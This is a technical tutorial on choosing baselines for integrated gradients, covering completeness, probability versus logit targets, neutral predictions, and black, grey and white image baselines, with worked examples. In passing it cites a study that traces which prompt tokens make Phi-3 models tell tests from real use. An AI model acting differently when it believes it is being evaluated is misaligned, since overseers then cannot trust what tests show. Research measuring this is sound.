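# Choosing a baseline for integrated gradients in vision and language models

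## How integrated gradients works and what the baseline does

Integrated gradients explains a single output of a neural network for a given input, such as a photograph or a sentence, by comparing it with the output for a second input, the baseline, written x'. The method divides the difference between the two outputs among the features of the first input, which are the pixels of the photograph or the words and word fragments (tokens) of the sentence. Each feature's share is its attribution, which is negative if the feature lowered the output. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan introduced the method at Google in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017). The user has to choose the baseline, and different choices can give different explanations of the same output.

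People use attributions mostly to check whether a network relies on sensible evidence. Sundararajan and colleagues examined a network that sorts questions by the type of answer they need. The words "how many" counted towards a numeric answer, as they should, but the name "charles" counted towards a yes/no answer, an accident of the training data. Researchers now also apply integrated gradients to language models. *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (2026) uses the technique to trace which tokens in a prompt lead two Phi-3 models to classify the prompt as a test rather than as real use.

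### The number being explained

A network usually has many outputs, and integrated gradients explains one number at a time, the target output. An image classifier computes a raw score for every class it knows. These scores are the logits, and they can take any value, positive or negative. A function called softmax then turns the logits $z_1, \dots, z_C$ into probabilities:

$$p_c = \frac{e^{z_c}}{e^{z_1} + \dots + e^{z_C}}$$

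For instance, logits of 2, 1 and 0 become probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The probabilities always add up to 1, and they don't change if the same number is added to every logit. A language model works the same way, but its classes are the possible next tokens.

The target output can be a probability or a logit. Sundararajan and colleagues explained the softmax probability of the highest-scoring class in their image experiments, while *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of attribution methods, uses the logit. When a class has a probability of 0.999, a small increase in its logit raises the probability by only about a thousandth as much, so the gradient of the probability is close to zero even where the logit still responds strongly to the input. *Procedural Fairness via Group Counterfactual Explanation* (2026) explains the logit for this reason,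 in a model whose final step is the sigmoid, the two-class counterpart of softmax. The target output can also be the difference between two logits. The study of Phi-3 forces the model to answer "Evaluation" or "Deployment" and explains the difference between the logits of those two words.

Integrated gradients moves gradually from one input to another, so it needs inputs that can be interpolated. Pixel values can be, since there are greys between black and white, but tokens can't, since nothing lies halfway between "cat" and "dog". However, a language model first replaces each token with an embedding, a vector of numbers learned in training. These vectors can be interpolated, although most of the vectors along the way don't correspond to any token. Integrated gradients therefore works on the embeddings and gives every component of every vector its own attribution. Adding these up over a token's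 components gives one figure per token, as *Real Images, Worse Judgments* (2026) does for models that take both pictures and text.

### Averaging gradients along a line

The gradient of the target output measures, for each feature, how fast the output changes when that feature alone changes slightly. An attribution measures how much the feature contributed to the output. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks*, illustrate the difference with a model that predicts a person's capital in ten years as 1.05 times investment A plus 10 times investment B. Suppose the person has put 100,000 dollars into A and 1,000 into B. The gradient is 1.05 for A and 10 for B, so the next dollar would earn more in B. But of the final 115,000 dollars, A accounts for 105,000 and B for only 10,000. Multiplying each rate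 by the amount invested gives these contributions, and doing so assumes a baseline of investing nothing.

For a model as simple as this, multiplying the gradient by the input is enough. Neural networks bend, and there it fails. Sundararajan and colleagues give a one-variable example:

$$f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$$

ReLU, a common building block of networks, leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with 0. The function f rises linearly from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1, then stays at 1. With a baseline of 0 and an input of 2, the output rises from 0 to 1, and only x could have caused the change. But the function is flat at x = 2, so the gradient there is 0, and so is any attribution computed from it.

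Integrated gradients avoids this by collecting gradients on the whole way from the baseline to the input:

1. Choose the target output F.
2. Choose a baseline x' of the same shape as the input x.
3. Draw a straight line from x' to x. Its points are x' + α(x − x'), where α runs from 0 to 1.
4. Compute the gradient of F at every point of the line and take the average.
5. Multiply each feature's average gradient by the distance the feature has travelled, which is its value in the input minus its value in the baseline.

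For feature i this gives

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

In the example, the line from 0 to 2 passes through the points 2α. The gradient is 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second half, so the average is ½. The feature changes by 2, so its attribution is 2 × ½ = 1, which equals the rise in the output.

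A computer cannot evaluate the gradient at infinitely many points, so in practice a sum over m steps replaces the integral:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) \approx (x_i - x'_i)\,\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \tfrac{k}{m}(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}$$

With ten steps, the example gives 0.8 instead of 1 (taking the gradient at the kink, x = 1, as zero), and with a hundred steps it gives 0.98. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps were usually enough to approximate the integral to within 5 per cent, though they used 100 to 1,000 for a highly nonlinear translation system. The study of Phi-3 uses 50 steps, and *Real Images, Worse Judgments* uses only 8.

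### Completeness

That the attribution in the example equals the rise in the output is no coincidence. With any number of features, the attributions add up to the output at the input minus the output at the baseline:

$$\sum_i \mathrm{IG}_i(x) = F(x) - F(x')$$

This property is completeness, and its proof is short. Write g(α) for the output at the point α of the line, so that g(0) = F(x') and g(1) = F(x). As α grows, every feature moves at the constant speed x_i − x'_i. By the chain rule, the output therefore changes at the rate

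$$g'(\alpha) = \sum_i (x_i - x'_i)\,\frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}$$

Integrating a rate of change gives the total change (the fundamental theorem of calculus), so the integral of g' from 0 to 1 is g(1) − g(0), or F(x) − F(x'). Integrating the right-hand side term by term gives the sum of the attributions.

Kinks such as those of ReLU cause no problem if the line from the baseline to the input only crosses them, but the line can also run along one. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) gives the example of max(x₁, x₂) with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 1). Because x₁ and x₂ are equal everywhere on this line, the partial derivatives do not exist at any point on it, and the attributions are undefined.

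Completeness gives the size and sign of an attribution a definite meaning. A value of 0.3 means that the feature contributed 0.3 to the change from F(x') to F(x), and a value of −0.3 means that it lowered the output by 0.3. Gradients at a single point don't provide this. *Axiomatic Attribution for Multilinear Functions* (Sun and Sundararajan, 2011), an earlier paper on the same problem outside machine learning, gives the example of a firm whose spending is the amount it buys times the foreign price times the exchange rate. The amount goes from 4 to 5, the price from 1 to 12 and the exchange rate from 1 to 1.5, so spending rises by 86, from 4 to 90. Multiplying each change by the gradient at the final values gives attributions of 18, 82.5 and 30, which add up to 130.5. Averaging the gradient along the straight line instead gives about 8.6, 62.3 and 15.1, which add up to 86.

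Completeness also provides a way to check the calculation. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend adding up the attributions, comparing the sum with F(x) − F(x'), and increasing the number of steps if the two don't match. This check doesn't help in choosing a baseline, because the equation holds for any baseline.

In the one-variable example, changing the baseline from 0 to 1 makes the output 1 at both the baseline and the input, so the attribution of x falls from 1 to 0. Sarpong and Commey give a two-feature example in which the choice between two baselines affects only how the total attribution is divided. The function is x₁x₂ and the input is (1, 1), with an output of 1. With the baseline (0, 0), each feature receives ½. With the baseline (1, 0), x₁ receives 0 because its value is the same in the baseline and the input, and x₂ receives 1. Sarpong and Commey regard both answers as valid,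 each for its own comparison. The output is 0 at both baselines, so choosing a baseline with zero output does not by itself determine how the attribution is divided.

The straight line from the baseline to the input is also a choice, because a curved path between the same two points gives the same total attribution but can divide it differently among the features. Sundararajan and colleagues preferred the straight line partly because it is simple and partly because it gives interchangeable features equal attributions. Two features are interchangeable in this sense if swapping them never changes the output and they have equal values in the input and equal values in the baseline.

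### Why there has to be a baseline

Sundararajan and colleagues justify using a baseline by pointing to how people assign blame. When people blame an event on a cause, they compare what happened with what would have happened without that cause. Attributing a model's output to a pixel or a word involves the same kind of comparison, and the baseline represents the absence of that pixel or word.

Ancona and colleagues explain that with current neural network architectures, one cannot remove a feature without retraining the network. An image classifier needs a value for every pixel, even one that is meant to be missing. The baseline therefore has to be an input like any other, which makes it ambiguous whether a given value marks a missing feature or is a real observation. A black pixel, for example, may be a placeholder or part of a blackbird. The problem of defining what it means for a feature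 to be absent when the input must still contain a value for it is called missingness.

Choosing a baseline is hardly a problem in the field that integrated gradients comes from. The method applies to neural networks a cost-sharing rule that goes back to Robert Aumann and Lloyd Shapley's 1974 work on game theory. According to Samet, Tauman and Zang (1984), the rule was first used in practice to set telephone rates at Cornell University. The university bought telephone service in bulk and many small users had to pay for it. In *Internal Telephone Billing Rates*, Billera, Heath and Raanan (1978) looked for rates that were fair and covered all costs. In such a problem, the inputs are the users' demands, the function F is the cost of meeting them, and the attributions are the bills. Completeness means that the bills add up to the cost.

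Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022), in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method*, list the standard assumptions in cost-sharing, which are that the baseline is zero demand, that zero demand costs nothing, and that more demand never lowers the cost, so no one's share is negative. For a phone service, zero demand clearly means making no calls, and because that costs nothing, the whole bill can be divided among the users.

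None of this carries over to a network automatically. The baseline need not be zero, the output there can take any value, and moving a feature away from its baseline value can lower the output as easily as raise it. These differences invalidated part of the method's original justification. Sundararajan and colleagues had used a cost-sharing theorem from Friedman's *Paths and consistency in additive cost sharing* (2004) to argue that only methods built on paths from baseline to input could satisfy a set of desirable properties, including completeness. Lundstrom and colleagues showed that this claim is false for networks unless the methods must also satisfy a further condition, that no feature receives a negative attribution if the output never falls as features move from the baseline towards the input. The formula and the proof of completeness are unaffected. However, the theorems compare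 methods for a given baseline and do not determine which baseline to use.

Some applications have an obvious baseline. *Shift-Invariant Feature Attribution in the Application of Wireless Electrocardiograms* (2026) explains heart recordings by comparing them with a recording of the same kind made at rest, a physiologically neutral state. The choice is less clear for weather and climate. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) considers it an advantage that an explicit baseline makes the question being asked clear, but finds no single "null" state of the atmosphere to use as one. The average for the day of the year, a reference forecast or another run of the same forecasting model could each be right, depending on what one wants to explain.

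Sundararajan and colleagues held that most networks have a natural baseline where the prediction is neutral. They gave the black image as their example for object recognition and advised users to check that the network's output at the baseline is close to zero.

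## Deciding what output counts as zero

Sundararajan and colleagues wanted a baseline to produce a near-zero output and to convey "a complete absence of signal". An input can meet one condition without meeting the other.

The output condition follows from completeness. The attributions add up to F(x) − F(x'), so if F(x') is 0 they add up to F(x), and one can read them as shares of the output without considering the baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues read attributions this way for a network that predicts whether a molecule is active against a given target, such as a protein. For one molecule, they reported that bonded pairs of atoms contributed 46 per cent of the prediction score and all other pairs contributed −3 per cent. Such percentages need a baseline output close to zero. If the output were 0.9 for the molecule and 0.3 for the baseline, the attributions would add up to only 0.6. The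 remaining 0.3 would not be attributed to any atom, because the network already produces it at the baseline.

The signal condition is needed because an image can score zero for one class while showing something else. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of an adversarial image, which is altered slightly to change a network's output. A tiny change to a picture of a microscope, for instance, could bring its score for "elephant" to zero. The altered picture would then pass the output check as a baseline for explaining a picture of an elephant. But every attribution contains the factor x_i − x'_i, so traces of the microscope could appear in the explanation along with the elephant. If the baseline carries no signal, whatever stands out in the attributions comes from the input.

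### What zero means on each scale

Sundararajan and colleagues defined F as a function with values between 0 and 1, so the score they wanted near zero was a probability. Softmax probabilities are always positive and add up to 1, so they cannot all be zero. In a three-class model, logits of (2, 0, 0) give probabilities of about 0.79, 0.11 and 0.11. Logits of (0, 0, 0) give the least committed output possible, but each class still has a probability of 1/3.

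With 1,000 classes, the check is instead too easy to pass, because the average probability is 0.001 for any input. Suppose a network gives an ordinary photograph of a microscope a probability of 0.99 for "microscope". If the remaining 0.01 is split equally among the other 999 classes, "elephant" gets about 0.00001. That is a hundredth of the 0.001 it would get from a network with no preference among the classes. A near-zero score for one class therefore proves little, and choosing the baseline with the lowest score would favour images that clearly show something else.

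Logits can be exactly zero, but the position of zero is arbitrary. Logits of (5, 3, 3) give the same probabilities as (2, 0, 0), so a baseline logit of 3 in one model can mean the same as 0 in another. Log-probabilities have a fixed zero, but it corresponds to a probability of 1, or certainty. A probability of 0.001 has a log-probability of about −6.9. Applying the near-zero rule to log-probabilities would therefore select a baseline at which the model is already sure of the class.

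Two further scales remove the arbitrary constant. One is the difference between two logits, which the study of the Phi-3 models used for the words "Evaluation" and "Deployment". Anything added to both logits cancels, and zero means the two words are equally probable. The other is the centred logit, a class's logit minus the average over all classes. The table gives the first class's score on each scale, with logits of (2, 0, 0) at the input and (0, 0, 0) at the baseline.

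| Target output | At the input | At the baseline | Total to divide | Meaning of zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.787 | 0.333 | 0.454 | The class is impossible |
| Log-probability | −0.240 | −1.099 | 0.859 | The class is certain |
| Logit | 2 | 0 | 2 | None by itself |
| Logit minus that of the second class | 2 | 0 | 2 | The two classes are equally probable |
| Centred logit | 1.333 | 0 | 1.333 | The logit equals the average logit |

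A centred logit of zero indicates neutrality only if every class has a centred logit of zero. For example, with centred logits of (0, 5, −5), the first class scores zero, but the model gives the second class a probability above 99 per cent.

### Probabilities or logits

The arbitrary constant does no harm as long as it is the same for every input, because it cancels in F(x) − F(x') and has no gradient. However, the amount added to the logits can itself depend on the input. Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?*, show that this changes the gradients of the logits but not those of the probabilities. If t(x) is the amount added to every logit, then

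$$\frac{e^{z_c + t(x)}}{\sum_i e^{z_i + t(x)}} = \frac{e^{t(x)}\,e^{z_c}}{e^{t(x)}\sum_i e^{z_i}} = p_c$$

so every probability stays the same for every input, while the gradient of each logit changes by the gradient of t. Training does not rule this out, because the usual loss function depends on the probabilities alone. *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability* (2020) makes the same observation and concludes that individual logits are "meaningless on their own".

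Adding t to every logit changes each feature's integrated gradients attribution by the attribution that feature would receive for t. If t is ten times the brightness of the top-left pixel, that pixel can receive a large attribution for a class even if it doesn't affect any probability.

Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores*, demonstrated the effect on VGG19, an image classifier. They used Grad-CAM, another gradient-based method, which produces a heatmap of the regions that matter for a class. They modified the model by adding to every logit ten times the sum of the activations in the top-left position of the last pooling layer. The probabilities didn't change, but the heatmaps for the logits moved to the upper left corner, away from the football or dog in the picture. The heatmaps for the probabilities didn't move. Lerma and Lucas made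 this change deliberately. They think ordinary training could produce something similar by accident, but they do not show a case in which it did.

They conclude that integrated gradients should explain probabilities. The gradient of a confident probability is near zero, but this matters less here because the method also collects gradients from earlier on the line from the baseline to the input, where the model is less sure.

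Some evidence favors explaining logits rather than probabilities. *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) tests attribution methods on models that respond to a planted trigger, so that the researchers know which pixels matter. Methods that integrate gradients did better when they explained logits. Hentschel (2026), in *Canonical Integrated Gradients*, a self-published working paper, also prefers logits, because softmax flattens out near 0 and 1 and mixes the classes together. For example, if a feature lowers the second and third of three logits from 0 to −3 and leaves the first at 2, the probability of the first class rises from 0.79 to 0.99.

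Hentschel uses centred logits, and these escape the objection of Lerma and Lucas. The logarithm of a softmax probability is the logit minus a term that is the same for all classes, and this term disappears when one subtracts the average:

$$\tilde z_c = z_c - \frac{1}{C}\sum_i z_i = \log p_c - \frac{1}{C}\sum_i \log p_i$$

The right-hand side contains only probabilities, so two networks with the same probabilities have the same centred logits. However, the centred logit of one class still depends on the other classes. In the example just given, the centred logit of the first class rises from 1.33 to 3.33, again because the logits of the other two changed. A user who only wants to know what distinguishes one class from a particular rival can avoid this by explaining the difference between their logits.

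### What counts as a neutral prediction

For a network with two classes, a score near 0 is a confident "no" rather than a neutral prediction. In *Using Attribution to Decode Dataset Bias in Neural Network Models for Chemistry* (2018), McCloskey, Taly and colleagues trained networks to predict whether a molecule binds to a protein. Taly is one of the inventors of integrated gradients, but the baseline recommended in this paper is "an uninformative input with a neutral prediction", with neutral set at 0.5, rather than an input with a near-zero score. A molecule that scores almost 1 is then about half a point above the baseline, and one that scores almost 0 is about half a point below it, so in both cases there is a difference to divide among the atoms. If the baseline scored 0, the attributions for a confident "no" would add up to roughly zero.

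McCloskey and colleagues used a molecule with all its features set to zero as their baseline. They found that they had to change the training to make the networks' predictions neutral for this input. Of the 99 examples in each training batch, 66 were copies of the baseline, half labelled as binding and half as not binding. When the same input has both labels equally often, a network minimises its error by predicting 0.5. This solution only suits people who are training their own model, because retraining an existing model would produce a different one from the model they need to explain.

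Under the uniform definition, a prediction is neutral if all classes are equally probable, which means 0.5 in a two-class model. *Maximum Entropy Baseline for Integrated Gradients* (2022) builds a baseline on this idea. The definition is simple and needs no data, but equal probabilities are often a poor description of knowing nothing about a case. Even without any context, a language model should give "the" a higher probability than "archipelago" as the next word.

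Hentschel therefore defines the neutral prediction as the best single prediction to use for every case. For a classifier this means the class frequencies, and for a model that predicts a quantity it normally means the average outcome. The class frequencies match a baseline of equal probabilities only if all classes are equally common. Otherwise, the choice between the two baselines can reverse an explanation. Suppose that 10 per cent of patients have a disease and a model gives one patient a probability of 0.3. Compared with 0.5 the prediction is low, and the attributions have to explain why the model rates the disease as unlikely. Compared with 0.1 it is high, and they have to explain why the model gives this patient a higher probability than most. On the logit scale of a two-class model, the attributions sum to −0.85 in the first comparison and +1.35 in the second.

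Class frequencies also depend on where one counts them. One of McCloskey and colleagues' datasets contains 934 molecules that bind and 14,290 that don't, so about 6 per cent bind. But they balanced the training batches, so the network trained on equal numbers of each. Either 0.06 or 0.5 could be used as the frequency of binding. Hentschel uses the average of the model's predicted probabilities, which gives a single value for a given set of inputs, but someone still has to choose the set.

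The average outcome is most useful as the neutral prediction where zero has no sensible meaning. In one of his examples, Hentschel explains a model that predicts the logarithm of house prices in Ames, Iowa. The average in the training data is 12.014, or about $165,000. A baseline with an output of zero would be a house worth one dollar, and nearly every attribution would help explain why the house costs more than that. With the average as the baseline output, the attributions explain why a house is cheaper or more expensive than usual.

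### Inputs with the same output

Settling on a neutral value determines the total that the attributions divide. It does not determine the baseline, because many inputs can have the same output. Sarpong and Commey's function x₁x₂, for which two baselines with zero output divided the total differently, shows how far this can go. For the input (1, 1), every baseline of the form (0, b) has an output of 0. Along the line from (0, b) to (1, 1), the gradient for x₁ is the value of x₂, which averages (1 + b)/2, and x₁ travels a distance of 1. The gradient for x₂ is the value of x₁, which averages ½, and x₂ travels a distance of 1 − b. The attributions are therefore

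$$\mathrm{IG}_1 = \frac{1+b}{2}, \qquad \mathrm{IG}_2 = \frac{1-b}{2}$$

The baseline (0, 0) splits the attribution equally, the baseline (0, 1) gives attributions of (1, 0), the baseline (0, −1) gives (0, 1), and the baseline (0, 3) gives (2, −1), which makes x₂ appear to have lowered the output. All four baselines pass the output check perfectly. With a baseline of the form (0, b), one can get any split that adds up to 1 by choosing b.

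Replacing zero with an average outcome still doesn't settle which baseline to use, because many inputs can produce that outcome. Hentschel illustrates this with the function (x₁ − 1)² + x₂, where both features vary around 0 with a standard deviation of 1. The average outcome is 2, and the inputs with that output form a parabola that includes (0, 1) and (−1, −2). The input (3, 0) has an output of 4, so its attributions sum to 2 with either baseline. They are 3 and −1 with the baseline (0, 1), but 0 and 2 with the baseline (−1, −2).

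### Fixing the output or fixing the input

Two papers from 2026 draw opposite conclusions from the tension between the original conditions. Hentschel starts with the output, because he thinks an explanation should show why the model made this prediction rather than a neutral one. He therefore requires a baseline that produces the neutral prediction. Many inputs do, so he averages the attributions over realistic ones. In their preprint *The Neglected Baseline in Model Interpretation*, Cui and Fan (2026) start with the input. They call the near-zero condition "actually incorrect" and want to choose the baseline without looking at the output.

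Hentschel's rule makes the size of the total meaningful for any kind of model. But a neutral output does not show that the model found nothing in the input, because strong evidence for and against can cancel. Take a model whose output is x₁ − x₂, with 0 as the neutral value. The inputs (0, 0) and (5, 5) both have an output of 0, although the second contains strong evidence in each direction. For the input (5, 0), the baseline (0, 0) attributes the whole output of 5 to x₁, while the baseline (5, 5) attributes all of it to x₂. Restricting the choice to realistic inputs doesn't solve this if conflicting evidence is common in the data. We still need a criterion like the absence of signal to tell the two baselines apart.

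The neutral prediction also depends on more choices than the word "canonical" suggests. Hentschel acknowledges that other questions call for other comparisons. He suggests comparing a rejected loan application with accepted ones to explain why a bank's model rejected it, and using the benchmark for girls to explain a newborn girl's predicted adult height. He regards these as special cases because they bring in additional information, while the overall average does not. But any overall average depends on which population is averaged, and a hospital's patients differ from the general public.

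Cui and Fan base their argument on DETR, an object detector that takes an image and returns the coordinates of boxes around objects, with class scores for each box. They find that the pixels, box coordinates and class scores, any of which one might want to set to zero, do not go to zero together. When they gave DETR a completely black image, it still returned boxes and class scores. Working back from a desired output to an input seemed almost impossible to them, so they start from the input, run the model on it and use its output as the point of comparison. In their view, the near-zero condition survived only because the original experiments were mainly on object recognition, where softmax pushes the scores of most classes towards zero anyway.

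The claim about softmax is right, as the arithmetic for 1,000 classes confirms. The DETR evidence is weaker than it looks, because the detector has a fixed set of outputs and returns boxes for any image, so the boxes for a black image do not show that it has detected anything. A coordinate of zero is also a position at the edge of the image, not a neutral prediction. By Hentschel's definition, the neutral value for a coordinate would be its average over many images, and the output for a black image might be much closer to that. The DETR experiment shows that zero can be the wrong target and that a black image does not automatically produce an output of zero. It leaves open whether some other input would give DETR a neutral output.

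Besides softmax, the structure of many networks also made near-zero outputs seem easy to obtain. Ancona and colleagues point out that many networks consist of layers that multiply their inputs by weights, add constants (biases), and apply a function such as ReLU. If all the biases are zero and the functions pass through the origin, an input of zeros produces an output of exactly zero for every class. They report that the output is often close to zero even when the biases are not. If these outputs are logits, the probabilities are then nearly equal, so the zero input is also neutral by the uniform definition. But such networks only tend to behave this way, and Ancona and colleagues call the choice of zero "reasonable, although arbitrary".

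The input rule is also difficult to apply, because one has to know which input carries no signal. Cui and Fan allow any image as a baseline but consider black the most natural, arguing that people and models both understand images through pixel values, for which zero is the implicit reference. Whether black carries no signal depends on the task. *Improving Interpretability in Medical Imaging Diagnosis using Adversarial Training* (2020) rejects a black baseline for photographs of skin because black is strongly associated with melanoma. A black pixel in a lesion would be identical to the baseline, so its attribution would be zero however much it mattered to the diagnosis. A rule that disregards the model's output can't detect this problem. Running the classifier on a black image could reveal it, since a high melanoma score would show that the model uses black as evidence of melanoma.

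It also means that attributions can no longer be read as shares of the output. Cui and Fan accept this and say that attributions explain only the difference between the outputs at the input and the baseline. Completeness makes that statement correct for every baseline, and sometimes the difference is all that is needed, as when a doctor compares a new scan with last year's. In other cases the loss is considerable. Suppose a classifier gives a photograph of a cat a probability of 0.9 for "cat" and gives a black image 0.6. The attributions add up to 0.3, and two thirds of the output remain unexplained. If the black image scored 0.95, they would add up to −0.05. They would then explain why the photograph gets a slightly lower probability than a black image, which is of little use to someone who wants to know why the model recognised a cat. Readers can notice this only if they know the output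 at the baseline, which Cui and Fan print beneath each of their examples.

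## Image models: black, white, grey, blurred and noisy baselines

Black is still the usual baseline for images. Myana, Jha and Wu (2026), in *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution*, used it for all the path-based methods they compared and called this standard practice. Its appeal is that a black image shows nothing to a human viewer, and *Guidelines For The Choice Of The Baseline in XAI Attribution Methods* (2025) observes that work on images mostly defines neutrality by what looks meaningless to a person. But a network's output for a black image can be far from neutral, and integrated gradients with a black baseline cannot give any attribution to the black parts of a picture. Code also often specifies the baseline as zeros, which do not always represent black.

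### The output for a black image

Lerma and Lucas (2022), in *Baseline Computation for Attribution Methods Based on Interpolated Inputs*, gave a completely black image to VGG19, which has 1,000 classes from the photo collection ImageNet. The model assigned a probability of 0.076 to "matchstick", 0.057 to "nematode" (a kind of worm) and 0.03 to "digital clock", while the least probable class got about 0.00001. If all classes were equally probable, each would get 0.001. (The paper also prints the highest probability as 0.76, apparently a slip for 0.076.) They don't investigate why these three classes came first. One possible reason is that photographs of all three often have dark backgrounds.

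How much this matters depends on whether the target output is a probability or a log-probability. If VGG19 gives a photograph of a matchstick a probability of 0.90, the attributions with the black baseline add up to 0.90 − 0.076 = 0.824. With a baseline at which all classes are equally probable, they would add up to 0.899. The black baseline therefore leaves about 8 per cent of the output unattributed, which many users could accept. On the log-probability scale, the total is 2.47 instead of 6.80, so nearly two thirds is unattributed.

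Totals also stop being comparable between classes. If another photograph scores 0.90 for the class that got 0.00001 on the black image, its log-probability rises by 11.4 from the baseline. Its attributions then add up to more than four times the first photograph's total, although both photographs have the same score. For low scores, the total can even be negative. If a photograph of a candle gets 0.05 for "matchstick", which is 50 times the neutral value, its attributions still add up to −0.026.

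A network's biases can make it give some classes a higher probability than others even when the input is all zeros. Such an input is certain to produce logits of zero only if the network has no biases and its activation functions pass through the origin, which are the conditions that Ancona and colleagues gave. Training normally moves the biases away from zero. For example, a network might have a single ReLU unit with a bias of 0.5, and two classes whose logits are 2 times and 0 times the unit's output. For an input of zero, the unit outputs 0.5, the logits are 1 and 0, and the first class gets a probability of 0.73. Activation functions can have the same effect even in a network without biases. Of the four that Ancona and colleagues tested, the sigmoid and softplus don't pass through the origin. The sigmoid turns 0 into 0.5, and softplus turns it into about 0.69.

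### When zero does not mean black

This explanation concerns an input of zeros, while Lerma and Lucas used a black image. The two are the same only if the network represents black by 0, and many networks don't. Preprocessing usually rescales pixel values before an image classifier receives them. The common procedure for ImageNet starts with values from 0 to 1, subtracts the average of each colour channel over the training images and divides by the channel's standard deviation. For red, the average is 0.485 and the standard deviation is 0.229, so the red value of a black pixel becomes (0 − 0.485)/0.229, or about −2.12. The table gives the red values of three colours on different scales.

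| Scale | Black | Average ImageNet colour | White | An input of zeros is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 0 | 0.485 | 1 | Black |
| −1 to 1 | −1 | −0.03 | 1 | Mid-grey |
| −1 to 0 | −1 | −0.515 | 0 | White |
| ImageNet normalisation | −2.12 | 0 | 2.25 | The average colour, a warm grey |

Ancona and colleagues' argument for zero is therefore an argument for grey on many networks, including their own image classifiers, which received values from −1 to 1. For a network with ImageNet normalisation, a black baseline is about −2.12 for red, −2.04 for green and −1.80 for blue. Entering zeros instead gives a grey baseline, with no error message and a plausible heatmap. Published descriptions don't always make clear which baseline was used. Myana and colleagues, for example, call their default a black image in one place and zero in another.

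Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, showed how much can depend on the scale. They trained a network to recognise handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard dataset, with pixel values from 0 for the background to 1 for the strokes. They then made a second network for the same digits with values from −1 to 0. It had the same weights, and only the biases of the first layer differed. If m is the amount added to the pixels, here −1, a unit with bias b in the first network has the bias b − w·m in the second, so that

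$$w\cdot(x+m) + (b - w\cdot m) = w\cdot x + b$$

Everything after this step is identical. The two networks therefore give the same output for the same digit, have the same gradients and reach the same 98.3 per cent accuracy. Kindermans and colleagues argue that a reliable method should also give both networks the same explanation, a requirement they call input invariance.

Integrated gradients with a baseline of zeros did not meet this requirement. In the first network, the difference between input and baseline is 0 for a background pixel and 1 for a full stroke. In the second, zero represents white, so the difference is −1 for the background and 0 for a full stroke. The strokes that make up the digit therefore get no attribution. When Kindermans and colleagues instead used a black image, defined as the lowest pixel value in the data, the baseline shifted with the inputs and the two networks'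 attributions were identical.

For integrated gradients, the result is more precisely a failure to specify the baseline, though they present it as a failure of attribution methods. The two all-zero baselines represent different pictures, and the attributions are correct for each comparison. The experiment gives a good reason to define a baseline as a picture rather than a number, but no reason to prefer black, because a white image defined as the highest value in the data would have passed the same test.

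A black baseline also failed when Kindermans and colleagues added a chequerboard pattern to every image and adjusted the biases to compensate. A uniform image with the lowest pixel value was no longer equivalent to a black picture, so the chequerboard appeared in the attributions. Some preprocessing used in practice subtracts an average image pixel by pixel, which also shifts different parts of the picture by different amounts. Creating the baseline as an ordinary picture and preprocessing it exactly like the input avoids the problem in both cases, because any pattern the preprocessing adds is in both x and x' and cancels in x − x'.

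### Pixels that match the baseline

Even with correct preprocessing, a black baseline gives black pixels zero attribution. Every attribution contains the factor x_i − x'_i, so a pixel that matches the baseline gets 0 however large its gradient is. Its value stays the same on the whole line from the baseline to the input, so it can't account for any of the change in the output. Pixels close to the baseline value also get less attribution for the same average gradient. On a scale from 0 to 1, a dark pixel of 0.05 needs an average gradient 18 times as large as that of a bright pixel of 0.90 to get the same attribution.

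The rule applies to each colour channel separately. A pure red pixel has red at its highest value and green and blue at 0. With a black baseline, only the red channel can receive an attribution, even though the pixel differs from a white one only in lacking green and blue.

Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines*, illustrate the effect with a photograph of a killer whale. The attributions don't highlight the whale's black parts. They note that this is central to a baseline's purpose. If black stands for missing information, a black pixel should get no attribution. But the whale's black skin is not missing information. Any other uniform colour has the same problem with objects of that colour.

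In some tasks, the dark pixels affected by a black baseline are the evidence itself. *Improving Interpretability in Medical Imaging Diagnosis using Adversarial Training* rejects a black baseline because dark skin lesions would get almost no attribution. The paper argues this from the integrated gradients formula and does not test it.

An image with two pixels, one of the lesion and one of healthy skin, shows that a black baseline can also assign the lesion's attribution to the wrong pixel. Suppose the melanoma score is 1 minus the average brightness. The lesion has a brightness of 0 and the skin 0.8, so the score is 0.6. A black baseline has a score of 1, so the attributions add up to −0.4. The lesion gets 0 and the skin gets −0.4, which only explains why a picture with some healthy skin scores lower than solid black. A white baseline has a score of 0. The lesion then gets 0.5 and the skin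 0.1, which identifies the dark pixel as the main reason for the score.

A black baseline is less risky when black pixels carry no evidence. According to the same paper, black is a common baseline for photographs of the retina, which doctors use to detect damage from diabetes. In many of these photographs, a black border surrounds a round, reddish image of the eye, so a baseline that hides the border removes nothing a doctor would look at.

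### Other ways to represent missing content

Each alternative to black makes a different assumption about what a pixel would look like if its content were missing, and each hides different parts of a picture. *Enhancing Visual Feature Attribution via Weighted Integrated Gradients* (2025) argues that no universally neutral image exists and that black, white, blurred and random baselines often give inconsistent explanations.

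A white baseline sets every channel to its highest value. It represents missing content as blank paper, which suits scanned text and drawings on white backgrounds. In photographs, it gives no attribution to white pixels, including those in snow, clouds and polar bears.

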